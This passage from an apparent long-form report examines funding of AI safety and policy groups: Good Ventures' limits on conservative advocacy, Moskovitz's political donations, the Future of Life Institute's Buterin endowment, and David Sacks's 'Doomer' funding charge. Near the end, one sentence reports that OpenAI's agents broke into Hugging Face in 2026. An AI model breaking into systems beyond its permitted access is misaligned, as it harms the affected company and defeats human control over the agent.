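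| Niskanen Center | Immigration policy, through three grants | Libertarian in origin, now closer to the centre |
| Horizon | Fellows in Republican and Democratic offices | AI policy, but no conservative advocacy |

These grants refute the literal claim that the funder avoided anything right of centre in any policy work. Habryka replied to the Norwegian example that he had been talking about American politics, where the party labels mean something different and Moskovitz has a reputation to protect. None of the four grants is an example of Good Ventures paying a conservative American group to advocate AI policy. Good Ventures had passed over the conservative AI policy groups that Open Philanthropy mentioned in October 2025.

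One participant tested Habryka's claim more broadly by giving o1-preview, an OpenAI model, a spreadsheet of Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants and asking about the grants' politics. He concluded that the public list contained no counterexample. Someone else suggested running the same search for left-leaning groups, and the model picked out pro-housing campaigners, animal advocates and health charities, few of which are meaningfully partisan. The results are weak evidence about bias, because very few of the grants went to openly political groups on either side and the public database is incomplete.

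The word "right-coded", which Habryka and others used, caused further confusion. Some participants thought Moskovitz's real objection was to people with racist views speaking at events connected to the rationalist community, the circle around LessWrong that values following arguments even to unpopular conclusions. Moskovitz did complain that this community made room for fringe opinions. But a donor can refuse to support such events and still fund a Republican think tank, so his break with Lightcone is poor evidence of whether he would fund one. Muehlhauser's statement is much better evidence because it is specifically about policy advocacy.

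In a separate defence, Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy's grantees often disagreed with each other and sometimes advocated nearly opposite policies, and that it had funded hundreds of people who rejected fundamental premises of its work on catastrophic risks. He later posted a list of staff and grantees who had criticised AI companies, but had to correct it because it included two journalists at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox that Open Philanthropy had never funded. Even the funder's own staff could mistake people with similar views for grantees. The remaining examples are evidence against the idea that Open Philanthropy tells its grantees to say the same things, but they don't show that its grantees cover the range between the two parties, since two Democrats can disagree completely about AI.

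### $123 million for Democrats

The suspicion of partisanship would have been weaker if Moskovitz had given less to one party. Technology leaders tend to spread their political donations across the spectrum, as Fortune (2024) noted after going through Federal Election Commission records, but his have gone overwhelmingly to Democrats and their allies. These are the totals for the last three presidential elections:

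| Election | Amount | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $25 million, with his wife | Washington Examiner |
| 2020 | $47 million, with his wife | Washington Examiner |
| 2024 | $50.7 million | OpenSecrets, reported by Newser |

The three add up to about $123 million, not counting midterm elections. The 2016 figure is the least certain. According to The Forward's *Facebook Co-Founder Dustin Moskovitz Gives $35M to Hillary Clinton and Demcrats*, the couple raised their pledge from $20 million to $35 million, with part of the increase going to voter turnout efforts. The Washington Examiner puts their spending against Trump that year at $25 million, possibly because it didn't count everything they pledged as election spending.

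Most of the money went to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they stay independent of the candidates and disclose their donors. LittleSis lists $46.9 million from Moskovitz to Future Forward, nearly eight times as much as to the next committee, Priorities USA Action. Future Forward bought television ads for Biden late in the 2020 campaign. Fox Business' *Facebook co-founder helps bankroll Silicon Valley anti-Trump ad blitz* reported that Moskovitz gave at least $22 million of the $66 million the group raised between the start of September and mid-October that year.

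In 2024 Moskovitz was the ninth-largest political donor in the country. Newser's *The Top 10 Donors in the 2024 Election* (2025) says that OpenSecrets, which compiles campaign finance data, classed only him and Michael Bloomberg among the top ten as solidly Democratic. Elon Musk gave $291.5 million to the Republican side, nearly six times as much as Moskovitz. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, came tenth with $42.4 million. Musk and Andreessen also had a strong interest in AI, but Moskovitz was the one whose foundation supported much of AI safety.

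American law bars a charitable foundation from giving to candidates or super PACs, so none of Moskovitz's campaign donations came from Good Ventures. Reporters and critics have often treated those donations and the foundation's grants as one story. In its 2024 profile of Moskovitz as a Democratic donor, the Washington Examiner wrote that his fortune was "routed through" Good Ventures, which it said backed a charity affiliated with OpenAI, though he still held billions of dollars outside the foundation.

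The Capital Research Center, the conservative watchdog that runs InfluenceWatch, wrote that Moskovitz and other billionaires in effective altruism had decided that the most cost-effective way to save lives was to support "big-government reforms and politicians". It cited more than $74 million that he had given to Democratic-aligned committees by 2022, a sum consistent with the other records. Its account of his motive fits the evidence less well, because Moskovitz described his national political work as "arguably not even EA", and the largest share of the couple's philanthropy has gone to global health. In 2016 he presented his donations as a patriotic effort to stop Trump, and party officials reportedly worried that he would abandon them once Trump was gone.

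Sometimes the two kinds of giving reached the same people. Color of Change, a racial justice organisation, received one of Open Philanthropy's criminal-justice grants, and LittleSis records $1.65 million from Moskovitz to its political committee. But no one can infer which AI rules a donor wants from gifts to Democrats, because both parties contain supporters and opponents of licensing and export controls. The donations prove that the couple are partisan. To argue that the AI groups are partisan too, a critic needs a link between the couple's politics and the choice of grantees, and Muehlhauser's statement of November 2024 supplied one.

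### How one donor's limits can tilt a field

A donor's party ties can make a field partisan even if no grantee takes instructions from the donor. Founders of new AI policy groups will consider who is likely to fund them, and if the largest donor won't support conservative advocacy, a bipartisan or technical institute is the safer choice. People with Republican experience then find fewer jobs that suit them and stay in other fields. The groups that do form hire people they know, who are mostly left of centre, and those staff go on to advise new founders and sit on hiring panels. After a few years, a conservative critic can cite the shortage of Republicans as evidence that the field leans left.

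Invented figures show how hard it is for smaller donors to offset this. Suppose that conservative groups make up 20 per cent of the good proposals in a field, and that one donor supplies 75 per cent of the money and funds none of them. If the other donors have no political preference, they give a fifth of their quarter to conservatives, which comes to 5 per cent of the total. To bring the share back up to 20 per cent, they would have to spend 80 per cent of their own money on conservative groups. If the large donor supplied only half the money, 40 per cent would do. In general, when a donor with a share *d* refuses to fund a kind of work that ought to receive a share *t*, everyone else must devote

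*t* / (1 − *d*)

of their giving to it. A result above 1 means that they cannot close the gap at all. Good Ventures was not as strict as the donor in this example, since it refused only "some kinds" of advocacy, but its share of the field's money was of this order.

Muehlhauser believed that a shortage of good proposals, not money, was holding the field back. His team had searched for right-of-centre opportunities for years, and only a few proposals had looked good enough. He therefore told would-be founders that the restriction should barely affect their plans. "Millions (maybe tens of millions)" of dollars were available from other donors, he wrote, and anyone who wanted to start such a group should apply.

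Habryka didn't believe him. He thought Open Philanthropy had little contact with the people who could do this work, partly because of its own earlier choices. He knew of one or two right-of-centre projects that had eventually found funding, and he thought Open Philanthropy's involvement had been slightly unhelpful. Muehlhauser suspected that his team had considered those projects weak.

Muehlhauser and Habryka may each have been right about part of the problem. Even if money was available to founders who applied, others may not have applied because they didn't expect to get any. A person deciding in 2023 whether to leave a Republican office for AI policy would have known that Open Philanthropy dominated the field and that its main backer was a Democratic donor, but not that tens of millions were available from other donors, because nobody had advertised the money. However, conservatives with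 a serious interest in catastrophic AI risk were probably scarce whatever any donor did, and a grant can't create them in a few months. A well-publicised offer of money would bring in many strong new proposals if Habryka's explanation is the better one, and few if Muehlhauser's is.

The vague boundary probably made things worse. A clear rule, such as one against funding groups that endorse Republican candidates, would leave everything else safe. Without one, a grantee that depends on Good Ventures for its payroll has to consider whether a conservative co-author or an event with a Republican senator might count against it at renewal, and the cautious choice is to avoid anything that might. In a reply to Habryka about the June cuts, Moskovitz acknowledged that his decisions were having a chilling effect, which he said he had not intended and would try to reduce.

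None of this helped his aims for AI policy. Republicans were about to control the federal government, and a donor who cared only about getting AI rules passed would have spent heavily on conservatives who could speak to them. Good Ventures declined to fund some of that work even though Open Philanthropy's staff called it urgent. This is evidence against the version of the single-network charge in which every grant serves a plan to regulate AI. It supports the milder criticism that one couple's party loyalties and worries about reputation limited what a whole field could do.

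### The donors who stepped in

Open Philanthropy said that other donors covered part of what Good Ventures would not fund. According to Muehlhauser, it advised more than 20 other philanthropists on catastrophic risks and had helped move tens of millions of dollars of their money in the previous year, some of it to organisations that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding. These donors turned down most of its recommendations, but several of them together often gave enough to fund a group. Muehlhauser said his team had consistently been able to find money for right-of-centre work.

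He did not name the donors or the conservative groups they supported, so readers could not judge how much of the gap the donors had filled. There are decent reasons for discretion. Muehlhauser noted that some organisations prefer funders without Open Philanthropy's connections to particular grantees and AI companies, and a conservative group might not want its backers to know who had introduced them. But discretion makes the field look more one-sided than it is, because Open Philanthropy's list of public grants omits the conservative groups it referred to other funders.

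Habryka and Muehlhauser also disagreed about the size of this outside money. Habryka said that Good Ventures supplied 95 per cent or more of all the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said that this was wrong, particularly for his AI policy team. Habryka then offered to bet that the figure was above 90 per cent across all causes, but conceded that it could be substantially lower in AI policy, where he knew less.

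Much of the difference came from how they counted. Muehlhauser pointed to a large pooled fund. Habryka estimated that donors other than Good Ventures were putting about $20 million a year into it, and he gave Open Philanthropy credit for half, reasoning that other people had helped bring those donors in. At half credit, it would take three such funds to reach 5 per cent of $600 million, whereas at full credit one fund would already supply more than 3 per cent. Neither calculation measures how much reached conservative AI groups.

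The two men did agree that it was no longer accurate to say Open Philanthropy "funded" the groups that Good Ventures paid. That common shorthand was harmless while the foundation accepted nearly everything. By late 2024 a group could have Open Philanthropy's support and still be unacceptable to Good Ventures, and Muehlhauser said his team was trying to drop the old usage. The distinction was useful to a conservative group, which could truthfully tell a Republican office that its money came from someone other than Moskovitz, though a critic could answer that Moskovitz's advisers had still arranged the funding.

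### The partial reopening of October 2025

On 1 October 2025, Berger announced that Good Ventures had relaxed several of its limits. It was again open to supporting research on digital minds, though Open Philanthropy had yet to decide which team would handle it or whether to invite applications. It was also willing to consider "a wider range of recommendations in right-of-center AI policy" and work in a couple of smaller areas such as macrostrategy, the study of very large questions about humanity's future. The foundation would judge proposals of these last kinds case by case for now, and Berger hoped to publish clearer criteria later. He did not mention the welfare of insects or wild animals.

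The phrase "a wider range" supports Muehlhauser's account over Habryka's, since it implies Good Ventures had already been open to some right-of-centre work. It also confirms that the earlier limits had excluded proposals Open Philanthropy thought worth recommending. Berger gave no reason for the change and played down its importance, saying that Open Philanthropy was working more with other donors and so could direct money to good projects whether or not they suited Good Ventures.

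The announcement improved a conservative founder's prospects, but the founder still couldn't count on funding. Under case-by-case review, applicants learn what the funder will support only by applying, and building a policy group takes years of hiring and making contacts. The founder would also have to weigh the money against how it would look to Republican staff, who could look up the group's main donor and find that he had given $50.7 million in the last presidential election, nearly all of it to help their opponents.

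## The Future of Life Institute: a group with its own endowment from Vitalik Buterin

A policy group that wants to be independent of Good Ventures can look for another donor, but a donor who gives year by year can also stop. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which makes grants and campaigns for limits on AI, stopped depending on such donors in 2021, when Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave it cryptocurrency that it converted into hundreds of millions of dollars. FLI no longer needs Moskovitz and Tuna's approval for its positions or its allies, but opponents still attack it over its funding.

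### Before the gift

Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna and Jaan Tallinn founded FLI in 2014. Its first large donor was Elon Musk, who promised $10 million for AI safety research in January 2015. Nearly 300 applicants responded to FLI's call for proposals. Open Philanthropy judged that Musk's money would not cover all the good proposals and added $1,186,000, which helped FLI fund 37 projects. Open Philanthropy's staff read first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei and attended the meeting where the awards were decided. They also wrote that they worried work in this field might provoke "counterproductive regulation", although they expected the grant to lower that risk on balance. This is evidence against the view that Open Philanthropy set out in 2015 to build a lobby for strict rules.

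Five smaller grants followed, bringing Open Philanthropy's total to $1,912,000 by 2020, about 14 per cent of the contributions FLI reported for 2015 to 2020. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has given $500,000, about a quarter as much. FLI was still tiny in 2020, when it raised $481,825 and paid no salaries.

### What Buterin gave and what it fetched

The creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, had sent Buterin half of their coins to promote it, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*. In May 2021 he gave many of them away. McGregor, Lau and Mukherji (2021), in *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?*, reported that he had sent an Indian Covid relief fund over 50 trillion of the coins and some other tokens, together worth an estimated $1.2 billion. An article on the site of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange,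 says that the relief fund received half of the donation and FLI the other half.

These were paper values, because few people were trading the coin and selling trillions of coins would push the price down. Buterin later said he had expected FLI to end up with between $10 million and $25 million, but by his account it got roughly $500 million.

FLI's records make his figure plausible and show where press reports of about $660 million come from. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a collection of the group's tax returns, lists $670.5 million in contributions for 2021. InfluenceWatch, citing a Politico report of March 2024, puts Buterin's gift at $665.8 million. That is almost all of the year's contributions, so it is evidently the value FLI recorded when the coins arrived, which was more than FLI ever had to spend.

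| Step | Effect on FLI's funds |
|---|---|
| Contributions recorded in 2021, nearly all from Buterin | +$670.5 million |
| Losses on sales in 2021 | −$123.6 million |
| Investment losses in 2022 | −$150.8 million |
| Left to spend or pass on | about $396 million |

The first two rows total $547 million, fairly close to Buterin's estimate. The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *Statements of Financial Position* show the 2022 loss but do not separate losses on unsold coins from losses on whatever FLI bought with the proceeds from the coins it sold. By the end of 2022, FLI held only $28,400 in digital assets.

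The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) *Finances* page calls the gift "unconditional" and says that part of the money serves as an endowment and that Buterin has no formal or informal role in decisions. The page doesn't mention the roadmap that Buterin said FLI had shown him, which covered all the major risks to humanity, together with "pro-peace and pro-epistemics initiatives". A roadmap isn't a condition, so FLI was free to change course, but Buterin had some reason to expect that it wouldn't.

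### Where the endowment is

FLI's latest balance sheet shows little money. Its net assets fell from $537.1 million at the end of 2021 to $11.6 million a year later, and were $4.3 million at the end of 2025. The drop in 2022 came from investment losses and $372.7 million in grants, many of them to organisations that FLI's leaders run.

Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a partial list compiled from tax filings, shows grants of $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation and $25.0 million for the Future of Life Foundation. (The Lightcone Foundation is separate from Habryka's Lightcone Infrastructure.) If FLI made both grants in 2022, about $185 million of that year's grants went to recipients not identified in the list.

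The Lightcone Foundation now covers FLI's expenses. It gave $4.25 million in 2023, $21.05 million in 2024 and $45.2 million in 2025. FLI's president, Tegmark, also leads the foundation, and FLI's executive director, Aguirre, sits on the foundation's board. According to Siviq, another compiler of tax filings, the foundation's president and treasurer have a family relationship.

Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* show that one donor supplied 99 per cent of FLI's income in 2025. By the usual measure, FLI is more dependent on a single donor than almost any grantee of Good Ventures. But that measure is a proxy for the risk that an outsider will withdraw the money, and FLI's donor is a sister organisation with overlapping leaders. FLI also says it has received more than 1,800 donations since its founding, though all its other donors together gave $36,821 in 2025.

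Under American tax law, FLI qualifies as a public charity because it is a "supporting organisation", a category that requires a tie to another charity but not a broad base of donors.

With its own endowment, FLI has mostly lost the check that a donor who can refuse funding provides on a group's leaders. An outside investigator questions a Good Ventures grantee whenever its funding comes up for renewal, whereas FLI's questions come from its own five directors and from a foundation that some of them help to run. In 2025, FLI paid members of its board $470,826 in payroll expenses and $333,185 in consulting fees. Neither sum is evidence of wrongdoing, and independent auditors checked the accounts.

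### How long the money will last

Kindora appears to put the Lightcone Foundation's assets at $174.4 million, probably for the end of 2024. Two years earlier, they were $147.7 million. The foundation gave away about $46 million in between, so it must have gained about $73 million from investments or new gifts.

Many endowments spend about 5 per cent of their value a year so that the fund never runs out. For the Lightcone Foundation that would be $8.7 million, and in 2025 it gave FLI more than five times as much. If a fund of size *F* earns a return *r* and pays out *W* at the end of each year, it lasts

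*n* = −ln(1 − *rF*/*W*) / ln(1 + *r*)

years, provided that *W* is larger than *rF*. With a 5 per cent return, $174.4 million would last about eleven years at the 2024 rate of payment to FLI and less than four and a half at the 2025 rate. The foundation also supports other groups, which shortens both estimates. Another few years like 2023 and 2024 would lengthen them, and so would any money that other related organisations still hold. But if FLI goes on spending as it did in 2025, it may have to look for donors again around 2030.

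### Grants, campaigns and lobbying

The figures in this table are in millions of dollars. Those for 2023 and 2024 come from the Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements*, and those for 2025 come from the following year's accounts.

| Year | Total spending | Grants | Marketing and communications | Payroll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 16.3 | 9.2 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 2024 | 17.4 | 7.3 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
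| 2025 | 46.2 | 26.7 | 5.8 | 5.0 |

FLI spends very little on formal lobbying by comparison. Its American lobbying filings total about $450,000 up to March 2026, all through the law firm Dentons, according to Congress.wiki. It declared no lobbying spending in Germany for 2025. Yet the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, names three people who lobby for it and describes meetings with members of the Bundestag. It also says FLI wants Germany to open talks on a treaty about autonomous weapons.

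Most of FLI's political work falls outside registered lobbying. In 2025, it spent nearly thirteen times as much on marketing and communications as it had reported in total for lobbying in the United States. Some of its grants also paid for advocacy. The Future Society received $120,000 for work on the EU's AI Act, and a payment of about $2.5 million supported several projects, including Encode, a campaign group, and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. But the total value of FLI's grants overstates its political spending, because it also funded the conservation of endangered species and research on nuclear war.

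### What independence allowed

In March 2023 FLI organised an open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments", which asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of researchers and technology leaders signed it, according to BlockEden.xyz (2026), a blog run by a cryptocurrency services company.

The organiser of such a letter needed to be able to offend people more than it needed money. FLI spent less than $1 million on marketing and communications in all of 2023. If an Open Philanthropy grantee had organised the letter, it would have been asking Anthropic to halt its main work while its own grant officer, Muehlhauser, sat on Anthropic's board. The head of a group whose grant was due for renewal might well have left that to someone else.

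No published evidence shows that Open Philanthropy discouraged anyone from calling for a pause. FLI had also published an open letter on AI in 2015, when it was small and raising money from ordinary donors. Its founders may have been more willing to campaign in public than the people who ran think tanks. If so, Buterin's money protected FLI's existing habit of public campaigning.

FLI's policy on donations is firmer evidence. It takes no money from governments, large technology companies or any company trying to build artificial general intelligence, such as Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI, both of which it names, although Musk paid for its first research programme. Few groups could afford to turn down all of these donors. RAND depends on federal agencies, and CSET has taken over $1 million from Google.org. A sceptical official can check FLI's claim against its accounts, which show that almost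 all its income comes from the Lightcone Foundation.

FLI could also look for allies on the right without worrying about Good Ventures' limits on conservative advocacy. The crypto news site COINTURK NEWS reported that Buterin has praised FLI's recent "pro-human AI declaration" for drawing support across ideological and religious lines. But a shared declaration is a modest form of partnership. None of the largest recipients on Kindora's lists is recognisably conservative or religious, though those lists do not cover the $26.7 million FLI gave away in 2025. FLI seems to have won these allies by agreeing with them on AI, which any group could try if its donors would tolerate it.

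### The charge follows the new donor

After Buterin's gift, critics could still accuse FLI of depending on a single funder, but they would now name Buterin. They could describe FLI as one crypto billionaire's project, and they would be right that he has given far more than anyone else. FLI itself calls him "our largest donor by far".

Reports on effective altruist money in 2026 also place FLI in Dustin Moskovitz's network. This is hard to defend, because the known support from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, consists of six Open Philanthropy grants, the last of them in 2020. Buterin's gift was worth about 350 times as much on paper as all six together. Kindora also lists a payment of $161,865 from FLI to the couple's own Good Ventures Foundation for a machine learning fellowship programme.

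A determined critic can still find links:

- FLI and the Lightcone Foundation have paid at least $33 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which also houses one of the couple's accounts. Anyone who treats every AI grant from that charity as Moskovitz's will sometimes be counting Buterin's money.
- The Center for a New American Security, a grantee of Open Philanthropy, appears on InfluenceWatch's list of FLI's main collaborators.
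- Tallinn, one of FLI's five directors, led the 2021 investment round in Anthropic that Moskovitz joined.

The third link matters most because it involves someone who helps make FLI's decisions. FLI acknowledges that Tallinn has donated in the past and says that he follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors. It refuses donations from Anthropic, but Tallinn has been a major investor in the company. His investment makes FLI less separate from the AI companies than its donations policy suggests. However, it doesn't connect FLI to Good Ventures' money, and FLI's call for a pause would have hurt Anthropic if the company had followed it.

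### Buterin's objections

On 13 March 2026 Buterin wrote a long post on X saying that he no longer shared FLI's approach. He said that after his donation it had made an "internal pivot" and adopted "cultural and political action as a primary method". Most of the coverage came from the crypto press, which had its own interest in Buterin, and it focused on the donor and his coins rather than the disagreement about AI policy. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?* was typical.

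Buterin argued that "large-scale coordinated political action with big money pools" often leads to a backlash, or to fragile and authoritarian rules. He was especially worried about laws that exempt national security agencies. He argued that governments can cause disasters too, such as leaks from government-backed laboratories. He prefers what he calls "d/acc", a programme of building open-source defensive tools that make dangerous technology less harmful without restricting who may develop it.

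FLI's accounts partly support his description. Marketing and communications grew from 6 per cent of its spending in 2023 to 13 per cent in 2025. Grants were still the largest item in 2025, at 58 per cent, close to their share in 2023. Some of those grants pay for advocacy, though, so the figures don't show how far FLI has moved.

His warning about big pools of money is reasonable, and FLI's experience partly supports it, because the size of the gift became a reason to distrust the group. But he seems to underrate the drawback of the alternative. If groups that want stricter rules stayed out of politics to avoid a backlash, the big technology companies would still lobby. Defensive tools might reduce the damage from a misused AI system, but they would not make any company test its models before release.

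The post matters more as evidence about who controls FLI. Buterin, who had given about $666 million on paper, objected in public to what FLI was doing. He had no grant to withhold, and FLI went against him on the choice between politics and technology. The accusation that FLI is his project therefore fails on its third premise, that the money shapes what the group says.

### Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

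Tallinn, who co-founded Skype, has also built the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a different kind of alternative to Good Ventures. It has no endowment from a single gift. In each round, a panel of recommenders rates the applications, software combines the ratings into suggested amounts, and the donors make the final decisions. Tallinn supplies most of the money, so he is the closest thing the fund has to a head. Tegmark and Aguirre, by contrast, run FLI with money that its donor can't take back.

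The fund gives grantees a second source of income but little security. Its money comes in rounds, and a group that relied on it would depend on one man instead of one couple. The fund is also not wholly separate from the couple, now that Moskovitz is paying for part of its main 2026 round. It overlaps with FLI through Tallinn as well, so a think tank with grants from both could list two donors, but Tallinn would have a say in each.

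Few groups could raise an endowment like FLI's. To fund a group permanently at a 5 per cent annual payout, an endowment must be twenty times the group's annual budget. The Horizon Institute, which spent $4.2 million in 2023, would need about $84 million. CSET would need about $280 million to replace the roughly $14 million a year that Open Philanthropy committed to it from 2019 to 2025. Buterin's gift was possible only because a memecoin happened to be very valuable when FLI sold it.

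Good Ventures could afford to endow a few such groups. The groups would no longer have to think about grant renewals, but critics could cite the original gift for as long as the groups existed. Moskovitz's team gave him a similar warning when he considered funding an independent grantmaker. He and Tuna would also have to accept that a group might spend their money on campaigns they opposed, as Buterin says FLI has done with his.

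## 2025: The White House and the AI industry take up the funding charge

In November 2025 David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion campaign by what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". ("Doomer" is an unfriendly name for someone who thinks AI may end in catastrophe.) Buterin's joke coins made up a large part of that figure, which the White House used against AI safety groups in general. OpenAI had by then subpoenaed several of its critics to find out who paid them, and a group of AI investors and executives had set up their own political fund. The people asking about the money, who in 2023 had mostly been reporters, academics and ethics watchdogs, now included a senior official and one of the largest AI companies.

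### Sacks's claim

In a post on X, Sacks claimed that a network of effective altruist billionaires, including Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried, had manufactured the public's distrust of AI, Roytburg reported in the Fortune article *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025). Sacks said that Open Philanthropy's "propaganda money" had bought a worldwide publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. He cited as evidence a poll in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 per cent of Americans, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

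Sacks's claim goes well beyond that of the critics in Politico's reporting, who were worried about a few dozen advisers and the offices where they worked. For Sacks to be right, the money must have changed the minds of millions of people, most of whom have never heard of Open Philanthropy or anyone it funds. The claim was also convenient for him as an official who wanted few rules, because the government would not need to act on public fear if donors had invented it.

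Open Philanthropy replied that AI had enormous potential but also posed some unprecedented risks, and said leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. It said it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage those risks. The statement Fortune printed did not dispute the $1 billion. Sacks continued on the same theme in January 2026, telling an audience in Davos that pessimism about AI was a "self-inflicted injury" (Fortune, 2026). Other parts of the administration joined in that year. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* traces the quarrel to a Defense Department post that read "Americanism, not Effective Altruism".

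### Where the billion came from

Sacks cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic. She had been adding up the movement's grants for at least two years, and her total grew quickly. She thinks the worry about extinction is an extreme ideology that a few rich people have paid to spread.

| When | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | $500 million since 2014 | Grants from Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, FTX's Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund |
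| Undated post on X | "over $1 Billion" | Two earlier tallies, of $500 million and $883 million, each with $665 million added for the Future of Life Institute |
| End of 2024 | $1.6 billion | The same $665 million, about $780 million from Open Philanthropy, and other donors |

The first total comes from Techdirt's *2023*, her review of that year for a technology blog, and the last comes from its sequel, Techdirt's *2024*. The wording of the post on X, preserved in a bookmark collection called *Test Information Space*, most closely matches the figure Sacks used, though he could have quoted the larger one.

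About 60 per cent of the increase between the first total and the last comes from coins that Buterin gave in 2021 and Weiss-Blatt's first count missed, not from new spending. Her 2023 article still described FLI as almost 90 per cent funded by Elon Musk.

The value she gave them is also too high. Using the roughly $396 million that FLI had left after its losses would bring the $1.6 billion down to about $1.3 billion. Much of that $396 million could not have turned anyone against AI by the end of 2024 because it was still unspent. FLI's sister organisation, the Lightcone Foundation, apparently still held about $174 million at that point.

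The $780 million figure for Open Philanthropy has different problems. Weiss-Blatt combined three labels from the grants database: "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", "Global Catastrophic Risks", and a category for increasing the number of people working on such risks. She was right to look beyond the first label, but she treats all three as AI safety, even though global catastrophic risks also include pandemics and nuclear war. The database also lists a grant at its full value when Open Philanthropy awards it, even if the grantee will spend it over three years. Some promised money is never paid. Weiss-Blatt mentions one example, $400,000 that Bankman-Fried planned to give a YouTube channel before his fraud conviction.

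Even so, $1 billion was a reasonable figure for the field's philanthropic money by November 2025, and probably a low one. Without FLI, her 2024 total is still about $935 million, and Manifund lists another $566 million for 2025 alone. Pirate Wires, a technology news site, says six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism gave out $1.25 billion in 2025, but that figure covers the movement's giving in general, including to causes such as malaria and farm animals.

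Sacks used Weiss-Blatt's figure but described the money as propaganda. According to Fortune, she had counted spending on efforts to "study or mitigate" existential risk, a broader category that covers a mathematician's salary as well as an advertisement.

### Research, policy and publicity

Nobody has published a reliable split of the billion among technical research, policy work and public persuasion, and the database has no column for it. A few partial figures give a rough idea of the proportions.

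AlgorithmWatch reported in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies the social effects of automated systems, is sceptical of the focus on long-term risk, so it had no reason to make the funder's work look more technical than it was. The $336 million and the $780 million may cover different years and categories, and subtracting one from the other would not give the amount spent on advocacy.

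Open Philanthropy's known policy grants to CSET, RAND's technology work, Horizon and CNAS total around $150 million, close to a fifth of the $780 million. The true policy share must be higher, because this total leaves out smaller think tanks and every advocacy group. Fortune therefore made the opposite mistake, understating the policy funding, when it contrasted Open Philanthropy's "technical approach" with groups that press for heavy regulation. Critics could fairly say that the couple had spent heavily to shape what officials hear about AI.

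Spending aimed at the general public looks much smaller. Weiss-Blatt lists $7,533,224 from Open Philanthropy to Kurzgesagt, a popular science channel on YouTube, and $4,265,355 to Rational Animations, which makes videos about AI risk among other subjects. She also quotes Rational Animations on its discussions with the funder about leading viewers into an "intellectual rabbit hole", which sounds like an attempt to win converts. The two channels received $11.8 million in total, and FLI spent another $8.7 million on marketing and communications from 2023 to 2025. That makes about $20 million, or 2 per cent of Sacks's billion. Other grantees also talk to the press and the public, but they would have to spend many times as much for "propaganda money" to describe the whole billion.

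Funding journalism is more awkward for the donors. The Washington Examiner, which published its report on Horizon the same month as Sacks's post, also investigated the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places reporters at outlets such as Bloomberg, TIME and the Guardian and pays their salaries. *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* names four donors: Open Philanthropy, the EA Infrastructure Fund, FLI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The newspaper counted them as one network because all have strong connections to effective altruism. Tarbell's funding is fairly diverse by the ordinary measure, but this did little to protect it from criticism because the donors share the outlook that the critics object to. The payments give readers a fair reason to want the fellowship disclosed beside a story. Showing that the payments slanted coverage would require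 comparing the fellows' articles with those of colleagues on the same beat and finding a difference that story assignments don't explain.

### Other reasons to distrust AI

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism and sympathises with it, told Fortune that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. He added that a risk shouldn't be dismissed just because wealthy people believe in it. He is right about that, but it doesn't answer Sacks's point about how the public came to hold its views.

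The poll that Sacks cited cannot settle this either. China and the United States differ in politics, news media and recent economic history, any of which could affect how people answer a question about technology. A useful comparison would track American opinion over time, or compare places where grantees campaigned hard with places where they did not. In Davos, Sacks said that optimism about AI was "a lot lower" across Western countries. If so, something those countries have in common is a more likely explanation than a campaign by a few mostly American donors, although some of the donors' money went to Europe.

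Weiss-Blatt's own history of the period also fits Sacks's theory poorly. In her telling, the "AI panic" peaked and then fell back in 2024. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill that groups with effective altruist backing had supported, and the incoming Trump administration seemed less willing to listen to them. Yet the donors gave more in 2024 than before. If money drove public fear as directly as Sacks claimed, the panic should have grown.

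Events seem to change public opinion faster than grants do. In 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, the pollster David Shor reported that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who shares the safety groups' fears, relays Shor's results in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. 80 per cent of voters thought it likely that AI would cause widespread job losses within ten years, and 64 per cent thought it could threaten humanity's survival, but AI still ranked only 22nd among 39 issues.

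A majority, 64 per cent, now takes seriously the danger that Adelstein said people were not worried about, which is a problem for his argument. Safety groups had spent years making that danger familiar, and their work probably helped some people interpret the news when it came. Sacks could claim that much, but it does not show that the fear would not exist without those groups.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

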